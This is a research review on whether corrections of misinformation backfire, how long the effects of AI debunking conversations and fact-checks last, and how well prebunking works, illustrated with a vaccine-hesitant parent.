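People often give slightly different answers when they rate the same claim twice. Suppose 100 parents each have a settled belief in the autism claim of 30 out of 100. Each time they are asked, a random half answer 20 and the other half answer 40. A leaflet then lowers every parent's settled belief by 5 points, so their second answers are 15 or 35.

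| First answer | Average second answer without the leaflet | Average second answer with the leaflet |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (50 parents) | 30 | 25 |
| 40 (50 parents) | 30 | 25 |

A researcher who looked only at the parents who first answered 20 would see their average rise to 25 after the leaflet, and might report a backfire effect. Half of them would have raised their rating by 15 points. But all of these parents happened to answer low the first time, so their second answers were likely to be higher whatever they read, an effect called *regression to the mean*. The control group shows that this would be a mistake, because without the leaflet the same parents' average would have risen to 30.

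*Searching for the Backfire Effect* (Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer, 2020) makes the same point with simulated data. It also reviews the published experiments, in which backfire appeared in 37% of results based on a single question but only 8% of those based on several questions, which usually measure a belief more reliably. The groups that showed it varied suspiciously from study to study: Republicans in one, Republicans with a strong interest in politics in another, and politically knowledgeable supporters of Sarah Palin in a third.

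Regression to the mean cannot explain the original Iraq result, because Nyhan and Reifler asked each student only once. But unreliable answers also make chance differences between small groups larger, and a researcher who checks several groups is quite likely to find one in which the correction seems to have strengthened the false belief. Regression lowers the second rating of people who start near the top of the scale, so a study without a control group could miss a real backfire among the most convinced.

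Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues tested the explanation directly in two experiments, with 388 and 532 people. Participants rated their belief in 21 false claims from 0 to 10, on topics from the causes of the gender pay gap to whether the British spread Marmite is mostly meat. One group then read a short correction of each claim that cited a reputable source, and everyone rated the claims again three weeks later. In the first experiment, belief in a given claim rose by at least two points for an average of 13% of people who had read the correction and 24% of people who had not. In the second, the figures were about 14% and 25% (the article prints these two the wrong way round, as its own statistical test shows). Corrections therefore nearly halved the share of people whose belief rose by that much.

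Some claims "backfired" much more often than others, and these were mostly the claims on which the control group's answers were least stable. Differences in stability accounted for 37% of the variation in backfire rates between claims in the first experiment and 53% in the second. Claims that people considered important or had believed strongly were no more likely to backfire, although the theory of motivated reasoning predicts they would be.

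Another theory is that corrections backfire because they repeat the false claim, which makes it feel familiar and therefore true. Repetition alone does increase belief, and belief rose slightly on average in the control groups that saw the claims twice. But *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* traces the idea that repeating a claim in a correction has the same effect largely to one unpublished study of a flu vaccine leaflet. The 2020 review cites a meta-analysis of ten studies in which corrections worked about equally well whether or not they repeated the claim. An assistant can therefore restate the parent's belief before answering it, which makes it easier to show that it has understood.

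Nyhan now rejects the broad conclusion many people drew from his work. In *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, Nyhan (2021) argues that later research and media coverage exaggerated how general the effect was, and that corrections usually make beliefs at least somewhat more accurate. He attributes the persistence of false beliefs to other causes, and recommends weakening the links between false claims and group identities and reducing the flow of messages from politicians and the media that reinforce those claims. This is close to Levy's view that the surroundings in which people form beliefs matter more than any single correction.

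### Weaker intentions and wider doubt

Researchers also say a correction backfires when it makes people less willing to act on the truth, even if it doesn't strengthen their belief in the false claim. In 2014 Nyhan, Reifler and two colleagues gave parents information refuting the link between the measles vaccine and autism. Belief in the link fell, so the correction would have looked successful if they had measured only belief. But parents with the least favourable attitudes to vaccines became less likely to say they would vaccinate.

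Nyhan and Reifler found a similar effect in 2015 among people who were very worried about vaccine side effects. But the 2020 review reports that Kathryn Haglin repeated their experiment in 2017 with identical methods and questions and did not find the effect. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* describes another failed replication, of a 2017 vaccine experiment by Pluviano and colleagues. The replication used several questions for each measure and asked them before the correction, immediately afterwards and a week later.

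The evidence that corrections weaken intentions to vaccinate is therefore inconsistent, but we shouldn't dismiss the possibility. Parents can have several reasons for refusing a vaccine, and those who give up one may think harder about the others. The parent with the appointment might accept that the vaccine does not cause autism and then start worrying about seizures. An assistant that answers only the autism claim may leave that parent's decision unchanged or even make refusal more likely.

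Efforts to fight misinformation may also make people doubt true information. Hoes and colleagues (2024) tested fact-checks, media-literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. All three reduced belief in false claims, but they also reduced belief in true ones. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* found that short videos about manipulative techniques made viewers somewhat worse at judging content that used no such technique, perhaps because they had become too alert and saw the techniques in harmless material. These side effects were usually small and did not appear in every context.

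An intervention can make people better at telling true claims from false ones and still lower their belief in the true ones. Suppose average belief in a false claim falls from 60 to 50 while belief in a true one falls from 70 to 66. The gap grows from 10 points to 16, so people are better at telling the two apart. For people who distrust institutions, the drop in belief in true claims could matter more than this improvement, because they may already doubt much accurate information.

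Most experiments with debunking dialogues focus on one false belief, so they would miss much of this spillover. Their evidence is mildly reassuring. In the 2024 experiments, the model did not reduce belief in the few real conspiracies that participants named, and after the Kirk assassination, the dialogue raised trust in the official explanation. Researchers could easily add some true but surprising claims about medicine or government to the final questionnaire and see whether people believe them less after the conversation.

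### The dispute over an average

Chan and Albarracín's *A meta-analysis of correction effects in science-relevant misinformation* (2023) reports the most pessimistic recent finding about scientific corrections. It combined 205 results from 74 reports, with 60,861 participants, and concluded that attempts to debunk misinformation about science were on average unsuccessful. After correcting some coding mistakes, Chan and Albarracín put the average effect at d = 0.11, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.26. This average does not measure how far corrections lower belief, although some readers took it to mean that corrections hardly work.

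Suppose people who have never read a certain false claim about a vaccine rate it 30 out of 100, people who have just read it rate it 70, and people who read it and then a correction rate it 50. Two comparisons are possible:

- The *correction effect* is how far the correction lowered belief: 70 − 50 = 20 points.
- The *persistence effect* is how much of the misinformation's influence remained: 50 − 30 = 20 points.

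Chan and Albarracín gave persistence effects a minus sign and averaged them with correction effects. In this example, the correction undid 20 of the 40 points of damage, so the average is (20 − 20)/2 = 0. A correction that undid 40% of the damage would lower belief by 16 points and leave 24, for an average of (16 − 24)/2 = −4. Their definition would count this negative average as backfire, even though the correction reduced belief in the false claim.

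*Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (Butler, DeGutis and colleagues, 2025) objects that the null result came from pooling two distinct kinds of effect. In *Meaningless Means #4* (2025), the psychologist Joe Simmons separated them and found an average of d = 0.48 for correction and −0.39 for persistence. If the two counted equally, the overall average would be (0.48 − 0.39)/2, or about 0.05. It is 0.11 because more of the experiments measured correction (73%) than persistence (55%), and weighting by those shares gives (73 × 0.48 − 55 × 0.39)/128 = 0.11. The overall average therefore depends partly on which comparison researchers happened to make. Hu, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)*, reproduced the original main result from the published data and code, so the disagreement is mostly about how to interpret the number.

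Chan and Albarracín (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, answer that they never said corrections have no effect. Their original article reported the correction effect separately, and they now put it at d = 0.39 (interval 0.28 to 0.50). They pooled it with the persistence of misinformation because only 28% of the experiments measured both, and because they mainly wanted to find out what makes debunking more or less successful. They also found signs of opposite publication biases. Researchers who study correction seem to leave ineffective corrections unpublished, while those who study persistence seem to leave out cases where little misinformation remained. Combining the results made the overall pattern more symmetrical.

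The critics are right about the headline, since the average does not measure whether corrections work, even if two opposite biases partly cancel in it. Chan and Albarracín's point about publication bias still matters, because it suggests that the true correction effect may be smaller than 0.39. They are also right that a correction may weaken a belief without weakening it enough to change what someone does. Butler and colleagues accept that corrections often reduce the influence of misinformation but rarely eliminate it. Anyone advising the parent should expect some improvement from a good correction, though probably not a complete change of mind, and certainly should not expect backfire as the usual result.

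### Backfire among the most distrustful

Most of these experiments used ordinary survey volunteers. Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues note that they did not select extreme conspiracy believers, such as QAnon followers, and neither did most studies that reported backfire. It is still possible that corrections help most people but harm a small, very distrustful minority.

Such a reaction need not be irrational. Guess and Coppock note that people can follow Bayes' rule and still move away from evidence if they hold unusual views about when they would expect to see it. Suppose the parent is 80% sure that the vaccine causes autism. The parent thinks an agency would deny the link 95% of the time if it were real, to hide it, but only 80% of the time if it were not, because honest officials sometimes admit uncertainty. A denial then raises the parent's odds from 4 to 1 to 4.75 to 1 (4 × 0.95/0.80),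 and the parent becomes about 83% sure. The increase is small because the parent expects the agency to deny the link most of the time even if it isn't real.

On average, debunking dialogues have not backfired in the groups most like the parent. Belief fell among the most certain conspiracy believers, people with little institutional trust (though the researchers measured that trust afterwards), and people with negative attitudes towards COVID-19 vaccines. Participants who read that ChatGPT was biased against their party argued back, as Nyhan and Reifler's explanation of backfire requires, but they still ended up agreeing less with the false belief.

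Hostile arguments may be more likely to backfire than civil ones. In *Confronting Core Issues*, Velez and Liu (2024) asked Americans to name a political issue they cared deeply about and had versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 write arguments against their position. When the argument was passionate but civil, people's support for their position weakened by about half a point on a seven-point scale. In the next experiment, with 2,017 people, the model wrote emotional attacks. A person who supported free public college, for instance, read that the idea was absurd and that it was time to stop expecting handouts. People who received these attacks became slightly more extreme and more willing to defend their position. Because the measures had changed between the two experiments, Velez and Liu ran a final one that compared both styles on the same measures. Only the hostile arguments made people's positions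 more extreme.

These were single messages about policy, and people may react differently to a factual correction in a conversation. But Velez and Liu chose the issues each person cared about most, which earlier experiments had not done, and civil disagreement still did not make people more extreme. This gives an assistant speaking to a distrustful parent reason to be careful about tone, but not to withhold the correction.

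A correction may make some people surer of their belief even if it doesn't do so on average. Guess and Coppock explain that no experiment can rule this out, because researchers never see how the same person would have answered without the correction. But researchers can calculate the minimum share of people it made surer. If 12% of distrustful people became surer after discussing their belief with an AI, and only 8% of a similar group did so after discussing gardening, then the debunking dialogue made at least 4% of the distrustful group surer. If the two shares were equal, the dialogue might still have made some people surer, but it must then have kept at least as many others from becoming surer. The data from the 2024 experiments are public, so anyone could make this comparison for conspiracy believers in general, but making it for the most distrustful would take a new experiment.

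## How long do corrected beliefs last?

The parent might talk to an assistant weeks before the vaccine appointment, so a correction that wore off within days would be of little use. Persistence compares the later difference between the treated and control groups with the immediate one, so any later change in the control group matters too. In this invented example, the control group's belief keeps drifting down:

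| Average belief in the autism claim | Before | Immediately after | Two months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussed the claim with an AI | 80 | 66 | 70 |
| Discussed gardening | 80 | 78 | 76 |
| Difference | 0 | 12 | 6 |

Persistence is the share of a correction's initial effect that remains at follow-up, with the effect measured against a control group. Suppose belief in the corrected group falls by 14 points and is still 10 points down two months later, while belief in the control group is down 2 points at first and 4 points after two months. The correction's effect has shrunk from 12 points to 6, so persistence is 50%. A researcher who ignored the control group might report 10/14, or 71%. The control group's belief also drifted down in Rabb and colleagues' experiment on antisemitic theories.

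### Two months after a debunking dialogue

Costello and colleagues contacted participants in their first 2024 experiment again after 10 days and two months. The corrected data cover 748 people instead of 774. According to the abstract released with the corrected data, the effect was still present after two months. The figures below come from the original manuscript, so they are approximate.

The 10-day survey had 631 respondents, and the two-month survey had 529. Compared with the end of the conversation, their belief in the theory had changed by an estimated 0.6 points after 10 days and 0.03 points after two months, so close to 100% of the correction persisted.

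About a third of participants missed the two-month survey. The share was almost the same in both groups, and the treated people who dropped out had started with about the same level of belief as those who stayed. The dropouts could still have responded differently to the conversation, since someone who found it irritating might be less willing to come back. To check this, the researchers assumed that the 14% who did not complete the follow-up had gone back to their original belief, and the effect was still 12.7 points. But 14% is much closer to the dropout at 10 days than at two months. Under the harsh assumption that all of the 32% of treated people who missed the later survey had gone back to their original belief, an immediate effect of 16.8 points would have shrunk to about 11.4, or 68% of its original size.

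Participants had also rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories, most of which the AI never discussed with them. Average belief in the undiscussed theories that a person had believed beforehand fell by 9.4 points after the debunking dialogue and by 3.3 points in the control group, a difference of about 6.1 points. Two months later the difference was 5.3 points, or 88% of its original size. People had evidently learned something more general than a rebuttal of one theory.

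Costello and colleagues think the change lasted because people had thought the arguments through. They rely on a well-known psychological theory that people who weigh arguments change their minds durably, while people who respond to a speaker's image or an emotional appeal soon change back. The two-month result fits this theory but does not test it, because the experiment had no comparison group that the AI had persuaded by other means. The lower figure for antisemitic theories, 49% after only five weeks, is a reason not to expect nearly complete persistence every time.

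### Fact-checks that faded within weeks

The effects of fact-checks about COVID-19 were much less lasting. Political scientists tested them during the pandemic by surveying the same people several times in the United States and Great Britain. Half read four articles adapted from professional fact-checks, and the other half read four on unrelated subjects. The fact-checks addressed claims that hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19, that antibiotics treat it, that the Chinese government created the virus as a weapon, and that a group funded by Bill Gates had patented it.

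The articles immediately lowered belief in the claims by 0.23 points in the United States and 0.25 in Britain, on a four-point scale of how accurate the claims seemed. By the next survey, about a month later in the United States and two months later in Britain, the researchers could no longer detect any effect. Their estimates rule out a remaining effect of more than 0.055 points in the United States and 0.087 in Britain, so at most about 24% and 35% of the initial effects persisted.

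These surveys are unusually relevant to institutional distrust because they measured trust in health institutions before anyone read a fact-check. People with little trust in scientists, doctors and public health agencies responded to the fact-checks at least as strongly as people with more trust, and in some surveys seemed to respond more strongly. The estimates for the two groups overlap a good deal, and distrustful people may simply have had more false beliefs to correct. Still, the result counts against the idea that distrust of health agencies makes people ignore corrections about health. But nothing suggests that the effect lasted longer among distrustful people.

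Several differences might explain why the effects of debunking dialogues have lasted longer than those of these articles. The AI responded to each person's own reasons, while everyone in the fact-check group read the same four texts. Costello and colleagues selected people who already believed a theory and had them explain it in writing, which may have made them think harder about the reply. New claims about COVID-19 also appeared every day during the pandemic, whereas many conspiracy theories concern events that are long over.

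Corrections written in advance can also last, though, if people engage with enough evidence. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans' Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) describes an experiment with 871 Republicans just before the 2024 election. One group spent time with a large amount of accurate, politically balanced evidence about how trustworthy American elections are, while a control group read general political information. The evidence raised confidence in elections by 0.6 to 0.8 standard deviations, and the increase lasted. How long a correction lasts may therefore depend more on the amount of evidence and the effort people put into it than on whether an AI delivers it.

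### Political persuasion and the longest follow-up

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots that argued for a presidential candidate. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, more than 2,300 Americans took part in late summer 2024. Talking to a chatbot for about six minutes moved Kamala Harris's supporters almost 4 points towards Donald Trump on a 100-point scale, and Trump's supporters about 2.3 points towards Harris. The commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* reports that about a third of the effect remained a month later. That would leave a shift of roughly one point.

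In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed political issues with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Between 36% and 42% of the effect on their views remained after a month.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has the longest follow-up of any study of persuasive conversations with an AI. AI models and several kinds of human persuader, including champion debaters and professional canvassers, argued with British participants about ten policy issues. In September 2026, 5 to 10 months after the conversations (median 10 months), 2,782 participants rated the issues again. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), so between about 3% and 26% of the immediate effect could have remained.

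| Treatment | Time until follow-up | Persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Debunking dialogue about a conspiracy theory (Costello and colleagues) | 2 months | close to 100% |
| Fact-checks about COVID-19, United States | about 1 month | none detected, at most about 24% |
| AI arguing about political issues (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*) | 1 month | 36–42% |
| AI arguing for a presidential candidate (Lin and colleagues) | 1 month | about a third |
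| AI arguing about policy issues (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 5–10 months | about 14% |

In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, the AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as human persuaders did. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable, but that figure is too uncertain to show that AI persuasion lasts longer. The researchers had some reason to expect the AI's effect to fade faster. The AI sent long messages almost instantly, which may have left people less opportunity to think of objections, and opinions adopted without much scrutiny tend not to last.

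In a separate experiment that measured behavior, participants gave more of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children when an AI model tried to persuade them than when professional canvassers did. When the participants could donate again about four and a half months later, neither the AI's effect nor the canvassers' was detectable.

Political opinions are an imperfect guide to factual beliefs. A person who has changed their mind about a policy will keep hearing good arguments for the other side, while there are no comparably good arguments that officials staged the moon landing. The autism claim is also about a matter of fact, but the parent will probably keep hearing about it, as people did with COVID-19. A correction may therefore not last for this parent as it did for the people in the 2024 experiment.

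### Does debunking protect against the next theory?

If a debunking dialogue made people more careful about evidence in general, it should also help them evaluate conspiracy theories that emerge afterward. Costello and colleagues tested this by recontacting participants from their Trump and Kirk experiments after later acts of violence.

Two months after the shooting at Trump's rally, a gunman hid on Trump's property, and prosecutors charged him with attempted assassination. Of the 462 people who had held a conspiracy belief about the first attempt, 270 answered a survey about the second. Those who had been through the debunking dialogue were less likely than the others to think that only a powerful few would ever know the truth about the second attempt (odds ratio 0.52). If half of the others thought so, about 34% of the debunking group would. The result was similar for the belief that most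 people would never learn the truth, and both results held when the researchers adjusted for which participants had returned for the second survey. The researchers had not registered this analysis in advance, and the sample was small.

The follow-up to the Kirk experiment was larger, and its analysis was preregistered. Two and a half weeks after Charlie Kirk's assassination, an attacker shot people at a Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints in Michigan and set fire to the building. Of the 1,042 conspiracy believers from the Kirk experiment, 872 took a survey that began 11 days after the church attack. The debunking dialogue had no detectable effect on conspiracy beliefs about that attack. The estimated effect was a 0.5-point reduction (95% interval from a 3.3-point reduction to a 2.4-point increase).

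The same people scored 3.3 points lower on general conspiracy beliefs, such as that small secret groups control world events. This result only just reached statistical significance, and differences in who returned may have inflated it. On one of the original questions, about a cover-up of Kirk's killing, people who returned from the debunking group were somewhat less conspiratorial than those who did not, while in the control groups those who returned were more conspiratorial. When the researchers gave more weight to the kinds of people who were less likely to return, the difference shrank to 2.3 points and was no longer significant.

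The two attempts on Trump's life were more alike than Kirk's assassination and an attack on a church, so lessons from the first conversation may have been easier to apply in the Trump case. People were also less inclined to see a conspiracy behind the church attack, which left less belief to reduce. Alternatively, the Trump result may have been partly luck. Because both surveys asked about new events, neither shows how long people's doubts about their original theory lasted.

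### Tracking each person's change

Costello and colleagues made a second estimate using a method from Lin and colleagues. They tested whether the people whose belief fell most during the original experiment had weaker conspiracy beliefs later, rather than comparing groups. Suppose two people both rated their theory about Kirk at 80, and one person's rating fell to 50 while the other's stayed at 80. If people like the first later score 3.6 points lower than people like the second on beliefs about the church attack, then 3.6/30, or 12%, of the change has carried over. The researchers found that 12% carried over to beliefs about the church attack and 19% to general conspiracy beliefs.

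These percentages do not show that the change in belief about Kirk caused the later difference. The researchers randomly assigned people to conversations, but could not randomly assign how much each person's belief would fall. The person whose belief fell to 50 may be someone who accepts official explanations once somebody sets them out clearly, and who would probably have accepted the one for the church attack even without the earlier conversation. The method accounts for what people believed before the conversation, but not for how readily they change their minds.

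Costello and colleagues recognise the problem and call the result suggestive. They think confounding is unlikely because people gave their first two ratings only minutes apart. An outside event is unlikely to have changed people's beliefs in that time, but lasting differences in how people respond to evidence would still affect the result. The same caution applies to Rabb and colleagues' figure for antisemitic theories, which they calculated the same way.

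The two estimates for the church attack are compatible. The debunking dialogue had lowered people's belief in their theories about Kirk by about 7.5 points, and 12% of that is 0.9 points. The comparison between groups was too imprecise to detect such a small effect.

### Why beliefs drift back

People may forget what they were told. The parent might remember that an assistant disagreed about autism but not what the studies found, and so have nothing to say when the subject comes up again. People can keep a corrected belief after forgetting the evidence for it, because they often remember things without remembering how they learned them. But someone who no longer knows why they changed their mind is probably easier to talk out of the new belief.

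Beliefs can also drift back without forgetting. A study that the parent trusted had lowered their estimate of the chance that the vaccine causes autism from 80% to 29%, or odds of 0.4 to 1. Over the next few months, three friends each mention a child who seemed to change after the injection. If the parent thinks they are twice as likely to hear such a story if the vaccine causes autism than if it doesn't, each story doubles the odds. The estimate rises to 44%, then 62%, then 76%, close to the original 80%.

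The parent has remembered the study and calculated correctly, but from wrong assumptions. All three friends may have heard about the same child, in which case their stories count as one. Such stories would also circulate if the vaccine were harmless, because some children would show signs of autism soon after an injection anyway. If the parent understood that these stories are about equally likely whether or not the vaccine causes autism, hearing one would barely change the estimate. A correction that explains why people tell these stories should therefore outlast one that only reports the studies, though none of these follow-ups tested this.

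The people around a parent affect what the parent hears and how hard it is to disagree. A parent whose friends all refuse the vaccine may hear a new story about it every week and may lose friends by arguing. Levy would expect a single conversation to do little to counter that influence.

The existing follow-ups cannot show how much each of these causes contributes. The researchers who studied COVID-19 fact-checks suspected that the volume of pandemic news had overwhelmed the corrections, which would be a case of renewed exposure. An experiment could separate forgetting from exposure by asking people at the follow-up what they remembered of the correction and what they had since heard about the subject.

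Some of the apparent drift may exist only because participants first overstated their change in belief to be polite to the researchers. If politeness accounted for 2 points of a 12-point immediate effect, only 10 points of real change could last, and a later difference of 6 points would mean 60% persistence instead of 50%. Politeness is a poor explanation for what remains after several months, because people have little reason to keep up an answer they gave to please someone in a survey they may barely remember.

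### What repetition adds

The COVID-19 experiments also tested repetition by randomly assigning people to read the fact-checks in one survey, the next, both, or neither. Reading them a second time lowered belief by about as much as reading them the first time, but people who had read them twice showed no consistent benefit in an American survey seven months later.

Repeated conversations should help more when part of each one's effect lasts until the next. Suppose a conversation lowers the parent's belief by 12 points, half of the remaining effect disappears each month, and the parent has a new conversation every month. Just before the second conversation, belief is 6 points lower than it would have been without any. Before the third it is 9 points lower, before the fourth 10.5, and the figure approaches 12. This assumes that every conversation works as well as the first, which is optimistic,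 because the parent will have less belief left to lose and may get tired of the subject. If none of the effect lasts from one month to the next, as seems to have happened with the fact-checks, it never builds up.

An assistant has an advantage over a repeated leaflet because it can answer new questions. A parent who has just heard a story about another child can ask about that child. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise suggest that the practical importance of AI persuasion may depend on how often people talk to AI. But the parent has to think to ask, and someone who has gradually returned to the old belief may no longer see a reason to.

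For a vaccination, the timing of a conversation may matter more than how long its effect lasts. A correction the evening before the appointment has to last only until the next day, and the child stays vaccinated even if the parent's doubts return. But the second dose of measles vaccine usually comes a few years later, and no one has followed up with people for that long after a conversation with an AI.

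## Does warning people in advance work better?

A parent who gives up the autism claim will probably hear it again, and many new parents will soon hear it for the first time. Prebunking prepares both groups to hear it. It might suit people who distrust institutions, because they don't have to admit they were wrong.

### Inoculation theory

Most prebunking goes back to experiments that the psychologist William McGuire ran with American college students in the early 1960s. McGuire chose "cultural truisms", beliefs so widely shared that the students had never heard anyone question them, such as the belief that people should brush their teeth after every meal. An essay attacking a truism easily shook their confidence in it. Reading arguments in its favour beforehand gave them little protection, but they resisted the attack much better if they had first read a weak version of an objection together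 with a refutation. McGuire compared this to a vaccine, which prepares the body for a virus by exposing it to a weakened form.

A modern prebunk of this kind first warns people that someone may try to mislead them, which is supposed to motivate them to defend themselves. It then shows them how by presenting a weakened argument and refuting it. A prebunk for new parents might warn that some websites frighten people with stories of children who changed after an injection. It would then tell one such story and explain why the timing is misleading.

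McGuire was protecting beliefs that the students already held, whereas the parent with the vaccine appointment holds the false belief. Researchers call inoculation "therapeutic" when the people receiving it have already encountered the misinformation, and this kind is hard to tell apart from debunking in practice.

Training people to recognise a misleading technique, such as frightening language, might protect them against claims that nobody has predicted, whereas a prebunk covers only the specific claim it addresses. The trainers also don't have to settle what is true, which helps when the facts are politically disputed. But such training teaches parents nothing about vaccines, and a technique is an unreliable sign of falsehood, since many true stories about sick children are also frightening.

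### Learning to spot a technique

In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues tested five animated videos of about 90 seconds each. The videos covered emotionally manipulative language, incoherent arguments, false dichotomies (presenting two options as the only ones), scapegoating and personal attacks. Their examples were humorous and avoided politics to keep viewers from becoming defensive.

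In six experiments, 6,464 Americans watched either one of these videos or a video about freezer burn. They then rated ten invented social media posts, each of which either used the technique or was a neutral version of a post that did. The videos made people better at recognising the technique (d = 0.28 to 0.68) and, to a lesser extent, at judging which posts were trustworthy (d = 0.10 to 0.44).

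The researchers then ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube, where about 967,000 people watched for at least 30 seconds. Within a day, some viewers got a multiple-choice question asking which technique a headline used, and 11,432 answered. They recognised the technique about 5% more often than 11,200 similar users who had not seen a video. This was just below the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter. It amounts to at most four or five extra correct answers per 100 viewers, so at 5 cents a view, each extra correct answer cost a dollar or more.

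That is cheap, and advertisements reach people who would never visit a debunking website. But one of the test headlines was that people are either part of the solution or part of the problem, and recognising this as a false dichotomy is very different from doubting a friend's story about a vaccine. Every headline in the YouTube test also used one of the techniques, so a viewer who had become suspicious of everything would have been less likely to choose "none of these" and might have scored better without learning to tell good headlines from bad.

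### How quickly prebunks fade

*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with 11,759 people on how long prebunks keep working and whether reminders help. In the first, people read a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree about whether humans are warming the climate. Without a prebunk, the petition lowered people's average estimate of scientific agreement from 84% to 80%. Among people who had just read a prebunk, the estimate rose from 85% to 92%, so the prebunk evidently both informed and protected them. Other participants saw the petition 8 or 29 days after the prebunk.

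Another experiment used *Bad News*, an online game in which players spread invented misinformation to learn six common techniques. The others used a video about emotional language. Some participants also received a booster after 8 or 9 days.

| Prebunk | Effect immediately (d) | After 8–9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text about the climate petition | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
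| *Bad News* game | 0.78 | 0.24, not significant | not significant | not significant |
| Video about emotional language | 0.30 | not measured | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44, depending on the booster |

About 38% of the text's initial effect remained after 29 days, similar to the share that remained a month after an AI argued with British adults about politics. The booster's benefit is uncertain, because people who read the text twice did not do reliably better than people who read it once. The evidence on videos is also less settled than the table suggests. Maertens and colleagues conclude in one place that a video's effect can last a month, and in another that it stopped being statistically significant within two weeks.

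The video experiment compared three boosters, which repeated either the original video, only the warning about misinformation, or only the explanation of how to spot the technique. The explanation did best, with an effect of 0.44 after 29 days, compared with about 0.25 for the other two. The warning alone improved neither people's memory of the lesson nor their motivation to resist misinformation. Across the experiments, people's memory predicted their resistance better than their motivation did. This may be partly because attentive people remember more and also judge posts more carefully. Even so, the finding fits poorly with inoculation theory, which attributes much of people's resistance to a sense of threat.

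### Prebunks about election fraud

*Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility* (Carey, Fogarty and colleagues, 2025) tested prebunks on beliefs much closer to institutional distrust. Shortly before the November 2022 US elections, 3,772 Americans read one of three sets of articles. The first described Republican judges and officials who had rejected Donald Trump's claims of fraud in 2020, relying on the credibility of people who speak against their own side. The second, the prebunk, warned that politically motivated groups were trying to confuse voters, then explained the safeguards for postal ballots, drop boxes, voting machines and voter lists. The control group read about subjects such as hiking and sauces.

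In the control group, 72% said that Joe Biden was definitely or probably the rightful winner in 2020, compared with 76% of those who read about the Republican officials and 75% of those who read the prebunk. The differences were larger among Republicans, for whom the figures were 33%, 44% and 39%. In surveys one to three months later, the prebunk still lowered some beliefs about fraud, while most effects of the officials' statements were no longer detectable. But none of the later estimates differed reliably from the immediate ones, so this is weak evidence that the effects of prebunks last longer.

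The second trial, with 2,949 participants, took place in Brazil in February 2023, weeks after supporters of the defeated president, Jair Bolsonaro, stormed the country's Congress. Confidence in the 2022 election was 57% in the control group, 64% among people who read that Bolsonaro's allies had accepted the result, and 63% among people who read a prebunk about election security. Among the third of participants who felt most warmly towards Bolsonaro, either approach raised confidence from 20% to about 28%. The prebunk also weakened beliefs about fraud on all four measures, while the allies' statements did so on only one. These statements may have been weaker than the American ones, since one of the four articles quoted neutral observers instead of allies.

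None of this shows that timing gave the prebunks an advantage. Carey and colleagues assume that most of the Americans had already heard the fraud claims, and the Brazilian trial came after the election. Their prebunks differed from the officials' statements mainly by explaining how elections work rather than just reporting who had accepted the result. Research that compares the timing directly is inconsistent. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) cites one experiment in which debunking improved people's judgement of news more than prebunking did, and another that found the opposite.

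In a third trial, run in the United States in January 2023, Carey and colleagues tested whether the warning itself helps. Some participants read the election-security facts with a warning about misleading groups, and others read them without it. The facts alone improved five of the six measures of election confidence and beliefs about fraud, while the facts with the warning did not detectably improve any. The two versions differed reliably on only one measure, so the warning may have done little harm, but it clearly did not help much. Both versions made people better at recognising true and false statements about elections. The share who generally believed the false ones was 20% in the control group, 12% with the warning and 11% without it. Carey and colleagues concluded that people were responding to the new facts, much as Costello and colleagues concluded about debunking dialogues.

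AI can write such prebunks quickly. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation*, had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet write articles answering five rumours about American elections. In August 2024, 4,293 registered voters read either one of these articles or an AI-written article about remote work. Everyone then read an article promoting the rumour, adapted from the right-wing news site Breitbart. On a scale from 0 to 10, average belief in the rumour rose from 4.9 to 5.3 among people who had read about remote work but stayed at about 4.8 among those who had read the prebunk. A week later, the difference was smaller but still detectable. The prebunk also protected confidence in the national vote count, but that effect disappeared within the week.

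Most of the benefit came from preventing a rise in belief. The experiment can't show how far the prebunk would have lowered belief on its own, because everyone then read the Breitbart article. Claude also had an unusual advantage because it had seen that article before writing the reply, whereas an assistant preparing a parent for a conversation with friends would have to guess what they might say.

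Linegar and colleagues found no sign that the articles needed human editing. Reviewers refined Claude's instructions on one rumour, and Claude then wrote about the other four without their help. These unreviewed articles worked about as well, but each covered a different rumour, so the comparison is loose.

### Better judgement or more suspicion

People can reject more false claims just by rejecting more claims overall, without getting better at telling true from false. Suppose some parents judge 100 false and 100 true claims about vaccines. A *hit* is a false claim they call false, and a *false alarm* is a true claim they call false. The table shows how they might respond to two kinds of training.

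| | Before training | After training that only makes them more suspicious | After training that improves their judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims they call false (hits) | 69 | 84 | 84 |
| False claims they call true | 31 | 16 | 16 |
| True claims they call false (false alarms) | 31 | 50 | 31 |
| True claims they call true | 69 | 50 | 69 |
| Total mistakes | 62 | 66 | 47 |

A researcher who tested only false claims would find the two kinds of training equally successful. But the parents who became more suspicious now make more mistakes than before, because they reject half of the true claims.

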